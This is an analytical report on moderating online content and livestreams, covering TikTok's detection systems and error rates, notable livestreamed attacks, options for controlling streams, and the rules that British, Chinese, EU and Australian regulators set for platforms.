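Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, also recognises the risk of over-moderation, where platforms restrict lawful and harmless posts while trying to catch harmful ones. Its codes of practice tell large services to set targets for both the speed and accuracy of moderation, and to balance the two. A moderation team with only a speed target has a reason to remove anything doubtful.

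The mistakes are probably not spread evenly across countries. TikTok's error rate for automated decisions in late 2023 was 0.4% in Slovakia and 0.5% in Portugal, but 2.6% in Poland and 2.8% in Greece. TikTok's systems may work less well in Polish and Greek, or users there may appeal more often. The error rate counts only overturned decisions, so it can't be used to separate these explanations. If the difference comes from appeals, Slovak users may face as many mistakes but get fewer of them corrected.

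Platforms also don't always tell users when they suppress political speech. In December 2023 Human Rights Watch supported complaints that Meta was suppressing posts about Palestine without notice. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that Instagram had demoted posts with images of the war or pro-Palestinian hashtags. Meta blamed a bug. Whether or not the demotion was intentional, the users received no notice to appeal against.

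Mekić's case is an example of a more general problem. Posts about a harm use much the same words as posts that cause it, so a classifier that has learned the vocabulary of abuse or suicide will also flag posts by survivors, campaigners and journalists.

Many users respond with coded language, such as "unalive" for suicide or killing and "seggs" for sex, hoping the filters won't recognise the words. Rule-breakers do this too, which is the platforms' main argument against telling users when their posts are suppressed. But not telling them encourages everyone else to use coded language, because people who don't know why their view counts fell start avoiding any word that might be responsible, including words the platform never penalised.

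Once support groups and people encouraging self-harm both write "unalive", the word no longer helps a classifier tell them apart. If the platform adds "unalive" to a list of suspect terms, it suppresses the support groups again and they look for another word. Someone in distress who searches in plain language may also miss the posts meant to help. A notice identifying the problem would let an innocent author fix one sentence or appeal, instead of disguising everything.

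### A sound notice and appeal process

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) states that users can appeal when the company makes their content ineligible for recommendation, so such appeals are workable on a large service. A sound process would have seven steps.

1. **Record the decision.** The platform stores the rule, the part of the item that triggered it, the type of suppression, the end date and the version of the model. Without this record it can't write a specific notice or trace a faulty model's mistakes.

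2. **Limit the exceptions.** It withholds notice only for spam and similar abuse, or where the law forbids disclosure. Each exception has an expiry date, and a second person approves any that affect an established account.

3. **Send a specific notice when the suppression starts.** For the street fight, it could read: "We have stopped recommending this video to people who don't follow you. At 0:14 it shows a man being kicked in the head, which our rules on graphic violence don't allow in recommended feeds. An automated system made this decision. You can appeal within six months." The notice names the rule and the scene but not the classifier's score or threshold, which would mainly help people trying to stay just below it.

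4. **Let the author add context.** The person in the video may be a stunt performer, or the footage may be evidence of police violence. The Act doesn't allow platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, so a qualified person must be involved. That reviewer should judge the video before seeing the model's verdict.

5. **Decide quickly and repair the damage.** TikTok's median time for deciding an uploader's appeal in late 2023 was under five hours. If a review takes four days and a video usually gets 80% of its views in the first three, lifting the exclusion returns less than a fifth of the audience. The platform can boost the video to make up the difference, and it should cancel any penalty on the account.

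6. **Look for the same mistake elsewhere.** One successful appeal may reveal an error that affects thousands of similar videos whose authors never complained. The platform should find and restore those too, then add the case to the model's training data.

7. **Check the decisions nobody appealed.** Human reviewers judge a random sample, separately for each language and each type of suppression, and the platform publishes the results beside the number of successful appeals. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that it also declare an error target in advance. In their example, a platform with a 3% target reverses 47,000 of a million removals. It has then missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were not real corrections, and outsiders can work that out from the published counts.

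## Detecting and stopping an offensive livestream

A successful appeal can return a wrongly suppressed video to at least part of its audience. It does much less for a livestream, because the viewers have left by the time a person reviews the case. The opposite mistake, leaving a harmful stream running, is also permanent because people have already seen it.

TikTok suspended more than 42.8 million live sessions in the last quarter of 2025, a third more than in the quarter before, according to Communicate Online's *TikTok removes 11.7 million violative videos across MENA in Q4 2025*. That is about 465,000 a day. If a moderator spent one minute on each, the work would fill nearly 1,000 eight-hour shifts every day, not counting time spent on false alarms. TikTok also restored 3.75 million live sessions that quarter, but it is unclear how many of them it had suspended for safety reasons and how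 many it had penalised under its rules on earning money.

### How TikTok screens a stream

*Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams* (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that TikTok uses on its live service. The system cuts each stream into 20-second clips and takes frames, sound and text from each one. It then runs every clip through a classifier and a matching process at the same time.

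The classifier looks for known kinds of violation. TikTok trained it on 2 million clips that people had labelled. The matching process looks for resemblances to past violations, so it can catch things the classifier never learned:

1. A model turns the clip into a list of 128 numbers.
2. The system searches an index of past violating clips for the closest lists. It keeps separate indexes for copyright, duplicate streams and other policies.
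3. A second model compares the clip with each candidate, using both the pictures and a transcript of the speech. This step is necessary because many innocent streams share the same backgrounds and on-screen buttons.
4. The system checks whether the matches line up in time. If minute 3 of the new stream matches minute 10 of an old one, and minute 4 matches minute 11, the new stream is probably showing the same material.

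Fixed rules then combine the scores and decide what happens to the stream.

The classifier has to be small because it runs continuously. TikTok's version has 75 million parameters and processes 87 clips a second on one A10 graphics card. Each stream produces one clip every 20 seconds, so one card can handle about 1,700 streams. The largest version TikTok tested processed 14 clips a second, enough for 280 streams. To recover some of the lost accuracy, TikTok trained the small model to imitate a large one that needed too much computing power to run live. This raised the small model's average precision from 71% to 76%, compared with 80% for the large one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no training on TikTok's categories, scored 8%.

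At 80% precision, the classifier has a recall of 67%. Yew and colleagues report a recall of 76% for the matching process at the same precision in their summary, but between 66% and 71% in their detailed results. Matching adds about 22% to what the classifier finds. In a long-running A/B test, the classifier reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4% and matching reduced them by a further 2% to 4%, for a total of 6% to 8%.

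The classifier's categories centre on copyrighted broadcasts streamed without permission, such as sports events, films, television shows and music videos. These results therefore do not show how well TikTok catches violence or sexual content. Pirated broadcasts are also easier to detect in one respect, because a football match is recognisable in almost any 20 seconds, while a stream that ends in an assault may look ordinary until the assault begins.

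Other published work on livestreams concentrates on different harms. *Live or Lie* (2026) describes a detector that looks for risky live rooms by recording the user, time, type and content of each action in them. *Deja Vu in Plots* (Qiao, Liu and Ao, 2026) targets scams and coordinated abuse that recur across apparently unrelated streams. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) classifies chat messages on the streaming site Twitch, with up to 80% accuracy on a small sample from two channels. There is much less public evidence about detecting violence in live video.

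### What the error rates mean

If 1,000 streams break the rules, at 67% recall the classifier catches 670 and misses 330. At 80% precision, one in five of the streams it flags is innocent, or about 168 streams. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds that Yew and colleagues report.

| Precision at the threshold | Recall | Caught | Missed | Innocent streams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
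| 70% | 76% | 760 | 240 | 326 |
| 80% | 67% | 670 | 330 | 168 |
| 85% | 63% | 630 | 370 | 111 |
| 90% | 47% | 470 | 530 | 52 |

TikTok sets its automatic threshold at 90% precision, so without human help the classifier misses more than half of the violations. Moderators check the flags that fall between the 70% and 85% thresholds. In this example they would see about 345 streams, 130 of which would break the rules.

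The table counts each stream as one decision, but TikTok measured these rates on clips. A three-hour stream contains 540 clips, and the classifier can make a mistake on each one. If it wrongly flagged one innocent clip in 10,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 5% of innocent three-hour streams. At the same error rate, it would wrongly flag one in 10,000 innocent recorded videos, because it would judge each video once.

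Combining evidence from several clips reduces wrongful flags. When TikTok required matches to persist over 15 clips, or five minutes, the rate of wrongful flags fell from 0.04% to 0.01%, while the rate of correct flags fell only from 0.35% to 0.34%. This works for a two-hour pirated film but poorly for sudden violence. TikTok also averages scores over a sliding window, which can hide a single high score. If one clip in a window of 15 scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.11. To catch an assault, a platform needs a separate rule that lets one very high score trigger action.

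Yew and colleagues do not explain why a system with 47% recall cuts views by only 6% to 8%. One likely reason is that TikTok's other moderation was also removing streams in the comparison group, so the test measured only what this system added. Another is that many people may have watched the streams before the system acted.

### What a transcript leaves out

Transcripts leave out screams and tone of voice, so a system that relies on them misses some violations. They also leave out the laughter that shows an alarming remark was a joke, so the system flags some innocent streams.

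In Ye and colleagues' tests, using sound instead of transcripts clearly improved detection only for sexual content. Average precision for that category rose by 0.041 when TikTok replaced the transcript with sound and left the rest of the model unchanged, and by another 0.066 when it retrained the whole model. Switching an existing model to sound without retraining it would therefore give less than half of the improvement.

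Yew and colleagues found a similar effect for copyrighted broadcasts. Adding sound to their small classifier, before it learned from the large one, raised its recall at 80% precision from 45% to 57%.

Sound matters more for live video because the camera often points away from the incident. Someone recording themselves in one room may capture an assault in the next room only as noise. But the gains from using sound depend on training data, and Ye and colleagues warn that automatic quality filters tend to discard noisy recordings and less common languages. These filters are likely to discard live broadcasts from crowded streets, where platforms would most like to have good detection.

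### Deciding when to wait

A classifier that judges a livestream moment by moment will sometimes have to decide before a speaker has finished a sentence. *StreamSense* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can delay its decision. Every second, a small model estimates whether the last 32 seconds of video, speech and sound are offensive. The system can accept that estimate, get a better one from a large vision-language model, or wait for more evidence.

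It calls the large model when the small model changes its verdict or is not confident enough. The confidence it requires rises with *d*, the number of seconds since the large model last gave a verdict:

Required confidence = 0.5 + 0.5 × *d*/19

After 10 seconds the small model needs to be 76% confident, and after 19 seconds the system calls the large model whatever the small one found. The large model's verdict must pass a different test, which becomes easier over time. If *w* is the number of seconds since the system last made a decision, the rule is:

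Required confidence = 1 − 0.5 × *w*/7

Suppose a streamer says "people like that ought to be" and pauses. The small model is 60% confident that this is offensive, and ten seconds have passed since the last call, so the system calls the large model. The large model is 80% confident, but one second after the last decision the threshold for acting is 93%, so the system waits. Three seconds later the threshold has dropped to 71%, and the system acts if the large model is still 80% confident. The system can wait at most six seconds in a row.

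On a test of offensive video, StreamSense reached an F1 score of 72.1, against 68.5 for the large model alone and 63.9 for the small model alone. It used the large model for 27% of decisions, and its average delay was 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.8. Most of its gain over the large model came from waiting. A version that could call the large model but not wait scored 68.7. If the score excludes the postponed seconds, however, some of that gain came from skipping the hardest moments.

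The test also used recorded videos from YouTube and Bitchute instead of real livestreams, and it combined hatred, insults, sexual content, violence and self-harm into one category. Waiting is a good rule for speech, because the next few words may reverse the meaning, but not for a suspected shooting, where six more seconds add harm and probably little information.

### How much people see before the stream stops

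The exposure from a detected violation depends on the size of the audience and how long the platform takes to act:

Exposure = viewers × (clip length + processing time + decision time)

The table applies this to a stream with 5,000 viewers, assuming the violation starts at the beginning of a clip. TikTok's classifier takes about 0.4 seconds to process a clip, and its matching process takes about 4 seconds. The three minutes for a human decision is a hypothetical figure.

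| Response | Clip | Processing | Decision | Exposure (viewer-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier ends the stream | 20 s | 0.4 s | None | 1,700 |
| Matching ends the stream | 20 s | 4 s | None | 2,000 |
| Classifier flags it, moderator decides in 3 minutes | 20 s | 0.4 s | 180 s | 16,700 |
| Classifier flags it, moderator leaves it up for 15 minutes | 20 s | 0.4 s | 900 s | 76,700 |

The last row is based on TikTok's late removal of a stream in which a celebrity blogger harmed himself. In August 2026, TikTok blamed the delay on a moderator's error (Sinkewicz 2026, *TikTok says moderator error delayed removal of Perez Hilton's livestream*). The error let the broadcast continue for 15 minutes, according to *TikTok blames 'error' that allowed Perez Hilton livestream to continue* (Wells 2026).

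Streams that the classifier misses add even more exposure than slow decisions do. If it catches 47% of violating streams and the rest run for 15 minutes until somebody acts on a user's report, average exposure is about 40,500 viewer-minutes per stream, nearly all of it from the misses. Cutting the clip length from 20 seconds to 10 would reduce that average by about 1%. Catching 67% of violating streams would reduce it by 36%, and acting on reports within 5 minutes instead of 15 would reduce it by 65%. TikTok already processes streams so quickly that speeding this up would barely reduce exposure.

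### Christchurch and Buffalo

People can still watch a livestream after it ends if a viewer recorded it. On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the company's account, reports that the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live and that no one reported it during that time. The first report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

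The broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and Facebook did not interrupt it. Fortune (2022) made a common mistake in writing that Facebook took 17 minutes to remove the video.

The live broadcast produced at most 3,400 viewer-minutes of exposure. In the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, and the other 300,000 went up before Facebook took them down. If each of those 300,000 had ten one-minute views, they would have produced 3 million viewer-minutes, almost 900 times as much as the live broadcast.

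Facebook's Guy Rosen explained the failures in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The detection system had few examples of such attacks to learn from, and loosening it risked flooding moderators with similar-looking video game footage. Facebook also prioritized reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about recently live videos only if they mentioned suicide. The first report on the Christchurch video gave another reason, so it was routed through slower procedures, a fault that a better classifier would not have fixed.

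Copies were hard to block because people had filmed screens, cropped the picture and re-edited the footage, sometimes to defeat detection. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack to catch some that its image matching had missed. TikTok's matching process could also help catch such copies if staff quickly added a confirmed attack to the index. When TikTok upgraded that process, views of duplicate livestreams fell by 2.3%, though that figure covers ordinary duplicates, not footage altered to avoid detection.

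Twitch acted far faster three years later. On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. The company removed the stream less than two minutes after the violence began, which Axios' *Live streaming motivated the Buffalo shooter* (2022) confirmed with Twitch. Roughly 20 people were watching, judging by screenshots that Kotaku Australia described. Live exposure was therefore about 40 viewer-minutes, which is tiny compared with the figures in the table.

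Links to recordings stayed accessible on Facebook for hours. Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that even this short video could spread widely and inspire future attackers. Ending the broadcast quickly prevents most of the harm from most offensive streams, but the number of live viewers is a very poor measure of the harm from a filmed massacre, so a platform has to prevent recordings or block them everywhere.

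### A monitoring study of Polish livestreams

Attacks like these are rare. To study a more routine problem, researchers at CEE Digital Democracy Watch, a Warsaw think tank, followed 114 Polish-language accounts on TikTok LIVE from 18 October 2025 to 13 February 2026. They documented antisemitic conspiracy theories and calls for violence against Ukrainians, according to a summary by VSquare (2026), a Central European investigative outlet. TikTok removed three of the accounts during the study.

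The format makes these broadcasts hard to judge. A host invites other accounts to join, three to ten people talk at once on a split screen, and speakers come and go for hours. The violation may be one remark in a long discussion. Some participants used symbols that a classifier would probably miss, such as a French flag in place of the Russian flag, which has the same colours.

TikTok's rules exclude hateful conspiracy theories from the For You feed. Yet the researchers found streams containing them in the main feed of accounts that did not follow the broadcasters. In several cases TikTok also notified non-followers about active streams. The exclusion therefore failed at least sometimes, although the study does not give a rate.

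The study cannot show how much of Polish TikTok LIVE breaks the rules, because its sample was bound to contain a lot of extreme material. The researchers found accounts through hashtags, TikTok's recommendations, lists of known far-right figures and the guests on streams they were already watching. The sample also included ordinary political opinions, such as support for leaving the EU, that no platform should remove.

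The count of three removals may understate TikTok's enforcement, because TikTok may have interrupted streams or limited their reach without deleting the accounts. TikTok also does not archive live broadcasts for outside researchers, so nobody else can replay them to check the study's judgments. The study is good evidence that particular streams reached strangers against the rules, but weak evidence of how often TikTok's moderation fails.

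### Choosing a control

Platforms can limit a harmful stream before it starts, while it is running or by shutting down much of the live service.

| Control | Works best against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who may go live | New accounts made for abuse | Established, hijacked or purchased accounts |
| Delay the broadcast | Violations that software recognises quickly | Anything the software misses |
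| Withhold recommendation until a check | Streams that attract strangers quickly | Followers and people with a link |
| Escalate to a person | Doubtful cases | Overload and human error |
| Stop all or most live broadcasts | Many offensive streams at once | Nothing live, but it silences everyone |

#### Limits on who may go live

In 2022, Twitch let anyone with a registered account broadcast, according to Essence (2022). After the Buffalo shooting, James called for restrictions on livestreaming, the local television station WKBW reported. Platforms could require a minimum number of followers, but people can buy followers. In a German investigation covered by VSquare, journalists opened a basic TikTok account, joined some popular livestreams and soon received an offer of a thousand followers, enough to unlock the live feature.

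Verifying identity would be harder to evade, but it would shut out people with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as protesters. A platform could instead let new accounts go live only to a small audience. With a cap of 50 viewers, a 15-minute stream would cause at most 750 viewer-minutes of exposure, compared with 75,000 for an audience of 5,000. The cap would not have affected the Buffalo stream, which had fewer than 50 viewers, or the Polish broadcasters who already had followings.

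#### A broadcast delay

TikTok's matching process finishes 99% of clips within 6.3 seconds. A 30-second delay would give the system time to collect a 20-second clip, check it and end the stream before anyone saw the clip. Live exposure to the violations it catches would fall to nearly zero, and viewers would have no recording to copy.

After the Christchurch attack, Rosen rejected a delay on livestreams. He argued that a delay would not help because Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, and that it would slow user reports and the call to emergency services. The number of broadcasts is a strong objection if people have to watch them during the delay, but a much weaker one if software is already checking every clip. The objection about reports also looks weak for a short delay, since 30 seconds is little compared with the 29 minutes that passed before anyone reported the Christchurch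 video.

His better argument was that Facebook's software didn't recognise the attack, and a delay doesn't help if nothing flags the stream during it. Delays also spoil streams that depend on conversation, because viewers would hear the host's answers to their questions half a minute late. Platforms could spare most hosts by delaying only streams from new accounts or streams the classifier has already flagged as suspicious.

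#### No recommendation until checked

Excluding a livestream from recommendations limits exposure by keeping its audience from growing. Suppose a stream has 5,000 viewers when a violation starts, gains 1,000 a minute from the feed, and runs for ten more minutes. Exposure totals 100,000 viewer-minutes. If the platform excludes the stream after one minute, the audience stays at 6,000 and exposure falls to 59,500 viewer-minutes, about 40% less.

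Mistakenly excluding a stream from recommendations does little harm, so the platform can use a low threshold. On the earlier figures, excluding streams at the 70% precision threshold would catch 760 of 1,000 violations, while TikTok's automatic threshold catches 470. Moderators could then clear the 326 streams excluded by mistake. The platform also has to keep checking, for example by recommending a stream only while its most recent clips have passed. That rule would not help when the classifier doesn't recognise the violation, which is probably what happened with some of the Polish streams.

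#### Escalation to a person

When flags arrive faster than moderators can handle them, a suspected killing should go to the front of the queue however few people are watching, as the Buffalo shooting showed. Multiplying the number of viewers by the probability of a violation and its severity is a natural way to rank flags, but it can get this order wrong. Suppose one stream has 5,000 viewers and a 30% chance of showing nudity, with a severity of 1, and another has 20 viewers and a 60% chance of showing a shooting, with a severity of 50. The nudity scores 1,500 and the shooting 600, so a moderator would look at the nudity first.

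The August 2026 error on TikTok also shows that escalation needs a time limit. If nobody has decided within, say, two minutes, the platform could automatically stop showing the stream to viewers. For suspected self-harm or violence, it could also require a second moderator to agree before leaving the stream up. The platform should keep access to the video after cutting off the audience, because the footage may help emergency services find the person.

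#### A platform-wide stop

The other controls deal with one stream at a time, and attackers can overwhelm them by opening many streams at once, as in the December 2025 attack on Kuaishou. Suppose attackers open 200 offensive streams a minute and moderators can close 100. After half an hour, 3,000 are running. Doubling the number of moderators would only stop the backlog from growing. If the platform blocks all new broadcasts, the existing team can clear the 3,000 in another half hour.

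Blocking new broadcasts does much less damage than ending every stream, because innocent hosts who are already live can continue. A platform can escalate in steps, first blocking accounts that have never broadcast, then removing all live video from recommendations, then blocking all new streams, and finally shutting the service down. It needs to decide in advance how large a backlog triggers each step and who on duty can order it, because every minute spent finding an executive adds another 100 streams in this example.

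The Polish researchers recommend that TikTok LIVE remain suspended across the EU until TikTok has adequate moderation, transparency and archiving. That would prevent the abuse they recorded, but it would also stop all lawful broadcasters in the EU from using the service indefinitely. The researchers base their recommendation on 114 accounts, which they chose because they expected to find extremism.

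## What regulators require of platforms that carry livestreams

Laws on harmful content impose two kinds of duty. An item duty requires a platform to act on a specific broadcast, recording or post, usually by removing it within a set time. A systems duty requires the platform to run its whole service, including staffing, detection and feed recommendations, so that harmful content is rare and short-lived. Most countries that regulate livestreams use both, while the United States imposes very little of either.

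### What each duty asks when the content is live

A duty to act on individual items of content normally starts when the platform learns of the content or receives an order to remove it. That works for a recorded video, which will still be there an hour later, but a livestream is often over by then. Nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast until it had ended, so a law requiring removal within an hour of a report would have applied only to the recording and the copies that people uploaded afterwards.

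Even deadlines that sound strict allow a lot of exposure. If 5,000 people are watching a stream, a one-hour limit allows 300,000 viewer-minutes, compared with 1,700 when TikTok's classifier ends the stream automatically.

A systems duty requires a platform to have adequate systems in place before anybody complains. For live video, it covers whether moderators are on duty at three in the morning, whether a report of a shooting goes to the front of the queue, and whether the feed keeps recommending a stream to strangers after software has flagged it. Neither Britain's Online Safety Act nor the EU's Digital Services Act sets a minimum share of violating streams that a classifier must catch, so the text of the law doesn't settle whether catching 47% is adequate. Whether a platform has broadcast a murder doesn't show whether its systems are adequate either, because a murder can be streamed despite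 sound systems, and a platform with poor ones can go years without streaming one.

Item duties also tend to penalise platforms for leaving up illegal content but not for removing legal content. In the earlier example, wrongly removing the street fight did 9 units of harm and rightly removing it prevented 1, so the platform needed to be 90% sure before removing it. If the platform also expects a penalty worth 9 units for leaving up an illegal video, the benefit of rightly removing one rises to 10 units and the threshold falls to 9/19, or 47%. The platform would then remove videos that are as likely as not to be innocent.

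### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that let users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, design and run the service to reduce it, and minimise how long the most serious categories, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse, stay available. Once a service becomes aware of illegal content, it must take the content down "swiftly", but the Act sets no specific time limit. Other duties protect children from content that is lawful but harmful to them.

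Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures for meeting these duties. A service that follows the codes counts as complying, but it can meet the duties in other ways. In August 2026, Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) told providers to implement the recommended measures or use alternatives that meet the child safety duties equally well.

The Act also requires services to report child sexual abuse content to the National Crime Agency. This duty began on 7 April 2026 for services that carry user content, according to a timetable that Ofcom keeps updated (Ofcom, 2023). It covers all such content that a platform detects and has not already reported, so a platform that ends a livestream showing this abuse must also report it.

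#### What Ofcom proposed and what it decided

Ofcom's existing codes contained little about live video. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed adding measures for it, citing the riots after the 2024 Southport murders and the danger of a livestreamed terrorist attack. *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed that any service with livestreaming should have human moderators available at all times and a system that alerts it when a user reports a stream with a risk of imminent physical harm. It also proposed that platforms stop recommending anything that shows signs of being illegal until someone has reviewed it.

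Ofcom adopted two of the proposals early and announced its decisions on the rest on 16 November 2026. The table compares the original proposals with Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) and with what the online safety minister told Parliament the same day.

| Proposal in June 2025 | Position after 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Match uploads against known intimate images shared without consent | Adopted early, in force since 30 September |
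| Prepare a crisis protocol | Adopted early, in force since 2 November |
| Match uploads against known terrorist material | Adopted, awaiting Parliament |
| Detect child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before | Adopted, awaiting Parliament |
| Use automated tools to find grooming, fraud and suicide content | Not among the announced measures; Ofcom will consult on detecting a broader range of harms in spring 2027 |
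| Keep suspected illegal content out of recommendations until reviewed | Announced for children's feeds |
| Keep moderators available for livestreams, flag imminent harm and limit interaction with children's streams | Not mentioned in either announcement |

The last row leaves open whether Ofcom kept, changed or dropped the livestream proposals, which is the most important question for live video. The two announcements do not settle it, so platforms have to check the detailed decisions.

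The recommendation measure has become much narrower. The 2025 version would have protected every user, but the announced version, described in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), keeps suspected illegal content away only from children while the platform assesses it. In the earlier example of a growing stream, excluding it from everyone's recommendations cut exposure by about 40%. If a tenth of the newcomers were children and the platform excluded the stream only from their feeds, exposure would fall by about 4%. This would spare all the children who would have arrived later, which is the aim, but it would do little to stop the stream from spreading among adults.

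The terrorism measure relies on hash matching, which compares content with a database of known illegal material. It can catch recordings of an attack after somebody has added one to the database, but it cannot recognise the original broadcast, because no earlier copy exists.

The new measures are not yet in force. Murray told Parliament that either House could object during a 40-day scrutiny period, and that the measures would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issued them. Even ignoring the Christmas recess, they could not take effect before mid-January 2027. The culture department's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (DCMS, 2026) lists four amended codes and a new one on proactive technology.

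That is about nineteen months after the proposals appeared. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a post on an internet law blog, reports that supporters of the Act call its enforcement a paper tiger, while critics object to the over-removal built into it. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it has to consult, gather evidence, take account of human rights law and hear from the companies affected. Smith regards such delay as the usual result of giving a regulator broad powers limited by safeguards.

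#### Crisis protocols

Ofcom moved faster on emergencies. Its *Crisis response protocol* defines a crisis as "an extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the Act, the threat must also come with a sharp rise in related illegal or harmful content. Services whose risk ratings bring them within the measure must have a written internal protocol but need not publish it.

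According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom confirms platform crisis protocols under UK Online Safety Act*, a platform facing a crisis sets up a temporary response team as soon as possible, records its main decisions and reviews its performance afterwards. Large platforms also keep a dedicated channel through which the police can reach them. Ofcom can demand the review, which gives it evidence about the platform's systems that it could not get from the videos alone.

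The police channel may be the most useful part for live video, since a police alert led Facebook to remove the Christchurch recording. The protocol is also the natural place to set the triggers for a platform-wide stop. It will help less with a single attacker who has few viewers, since the sharp rise in content comes only when copies spread.

#### Children who stream

Over a quarter of British children say they have created a livestream, according to Ofcom's *Children who create and view livestreams*. Ofcom is concerned that adults use comments and gifts to groom children or to push them into sexual acts or self-harm. Its 2025 proposal would therefore require services to stop anyone, logged in or not, from commenting on, reacting to, recording or sending gifts to a livestream by a child in the UK, Esports News UK reported. Services would also have to try to block outside recording tools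 where technically feasible.

The government went further on 15 June 2026, when it announced age-based restrictions. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a ban on platforms providing their services to under-16s, and restrictions on harmful features that will also apply to gaming platforms. Smith quotes a minister as saying that the ban will cover platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have "an algorithm". That would cover most large livestreaming services. Reed Smith expects the first regulations before the end of 2026. Ofcom has already recommended four ways to check that somebody is 16 or over: matching a photo ID, using a digital ID service, checking through a bank and estimating age from a face.

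If the ban works, limits on interaction with children's livestreams will mainly affect 16- and 17-year-olds. Younger children who get round the ban will probably stream from accounts registered with an adult's age, where those limits do not apply.

For Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (September 2026), researchers went through the steps of signing up, watching and broadcasting. None of the sign-up processes required the kind of age check Ofcom recommends. Setting up a broadcast was easy, and users could skip the safety tools before going live. Content played automatically, and visual cues steered people towards livestreams, although younger users had some protections. Some services showed younger users features they were not allowed to use, which may have made those features more attractive.

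The audit also found that reporting took effort and that safety tools were hard to see. These faults seriously weaken any rule that relies on users to report harm, including the proposal to flag reports of imminent physical harm. The audit covered a limited set of services at one time, so it does not show how common the faults are across the industry. Its finding on age checks does fit Ofcom's survey of 125 services, in which only 41% reported using a type of age check that can meet Ofcom's standard, though that survey was not representative either.

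There is little sign yet that the systems duties have reduced the harmful content children see. Ofcom reported in October 2026 that most children had seen harmful content within a four-week period, with no significant change in the nine months after the child safety duties began. Ofcom called this "concerning", according to Reed Smith. The figures cover all online content, not just livestreams, and nine months may be too short for companies to rebuild their feeds.

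### China

A single provision of China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to manage what their users publish and to act on any prohibited content they find. A platform therefore cannot avoid liability simply by failing to look for prohibited content. When an operator finds such content, it must immediately stop transmitting it, delete it or otherwise prevent its spread, keep records and report it to the authorities. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 kept these steps and raised the penalties for failing to take them.

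Since December 2016, rules specific to livestreams have required platforms to be able to cut off a broadcast at once, to manage live comments in real time and to keep content and logs for 60 days. Users must register under their real names but may show any name on screen. Streamers must register with an identity document, or a business licence if they are organisations, while viewers can usually register with a phone number. Under the law on protecting minors, platforms may not open streaming accounts for children under 16, and 16- and 17-year-olds need a guardian's consent.

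In November 2020, the broadcasting regulator added a rule requiring at least one front-line reviewer for every 50 live rooms carrying entertainment or shopping streams. A platform with 100,000 such rooms open at once would need 2,000 reviewers on duty. An inspector can check this ratio more easily than a general demand for adequate moderation, but it does not guarantee quick action. A reviewer who looks at each of 50 rooms for ten seconds returns to the same room after more than eight minutes. If an assault began just after the reviewer looked away, an audience of 5,000 would watch about 42,000 viewer-minutes before the reviewer returned, unless software flagged the stream first.

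Chinese rules also cover material that is undesirable but not illegal. Under provisions in force since March 2020, platforms must guard against content such as sexual innuendo and gore, and may not show it in prominent places, including home pages and recommended feeds. The law therefore requires platforms to exclude from recommendations what other countries treat as borderline content. Officials also have wide discretion, because "vulgar" content has no precise limits.

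### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act forbids member states to impose a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. A platform that hosts illegal content is not liable for it until it knows about it, and must then remove the content or block access "expeditiously". It must also promptly tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A separate regulation requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority.

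The main duty covering platforms' systems applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their service every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, and harm to children and to people's mental and physical health. The assessment must consider how the recommendation system and content moderation affect these risks. Platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them, which may include changing the recommendation system. They must also pay for an independent audit.

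The risk assessment for a livestreaming service should cover whether the feed sends strangers to unchecked streams and how often the exclusion rules fail. The Polish monitoring study could not establish the failure rate, but TikTok could calculate it from its own records, and a serious assessment would include it.

British platforms prepare a crisis protocol beforehand and apply it themselves. In the EU, once a crisis arises, the Commission can act on a recommendation from the board of national regulators and require the largest platforms to assess how they are contributing to the crisis and to take measures against it. Because this decision passes through two bodies, it will come too late for the first hours of a livestreamed attack, though it may help in the weeks that follow.

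### Australia, Malaysia and Singapore

Australia passed its law on "abhorrent violent material" in April 2019, three weeks after the Christchurch mosque attacks. It covers recordings and streams of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping. Content and hosting services commit an offence if they fail to remove such material "expeditiously", a term the law does not define. They must also tell the Australian Federal Police within a reasonable time if the violence is happening or has happened in Australia. The prosecution has to show that the service was at least reckless, and a notice from the online safety regulator, eSafety, creates a presumption of recklessness.

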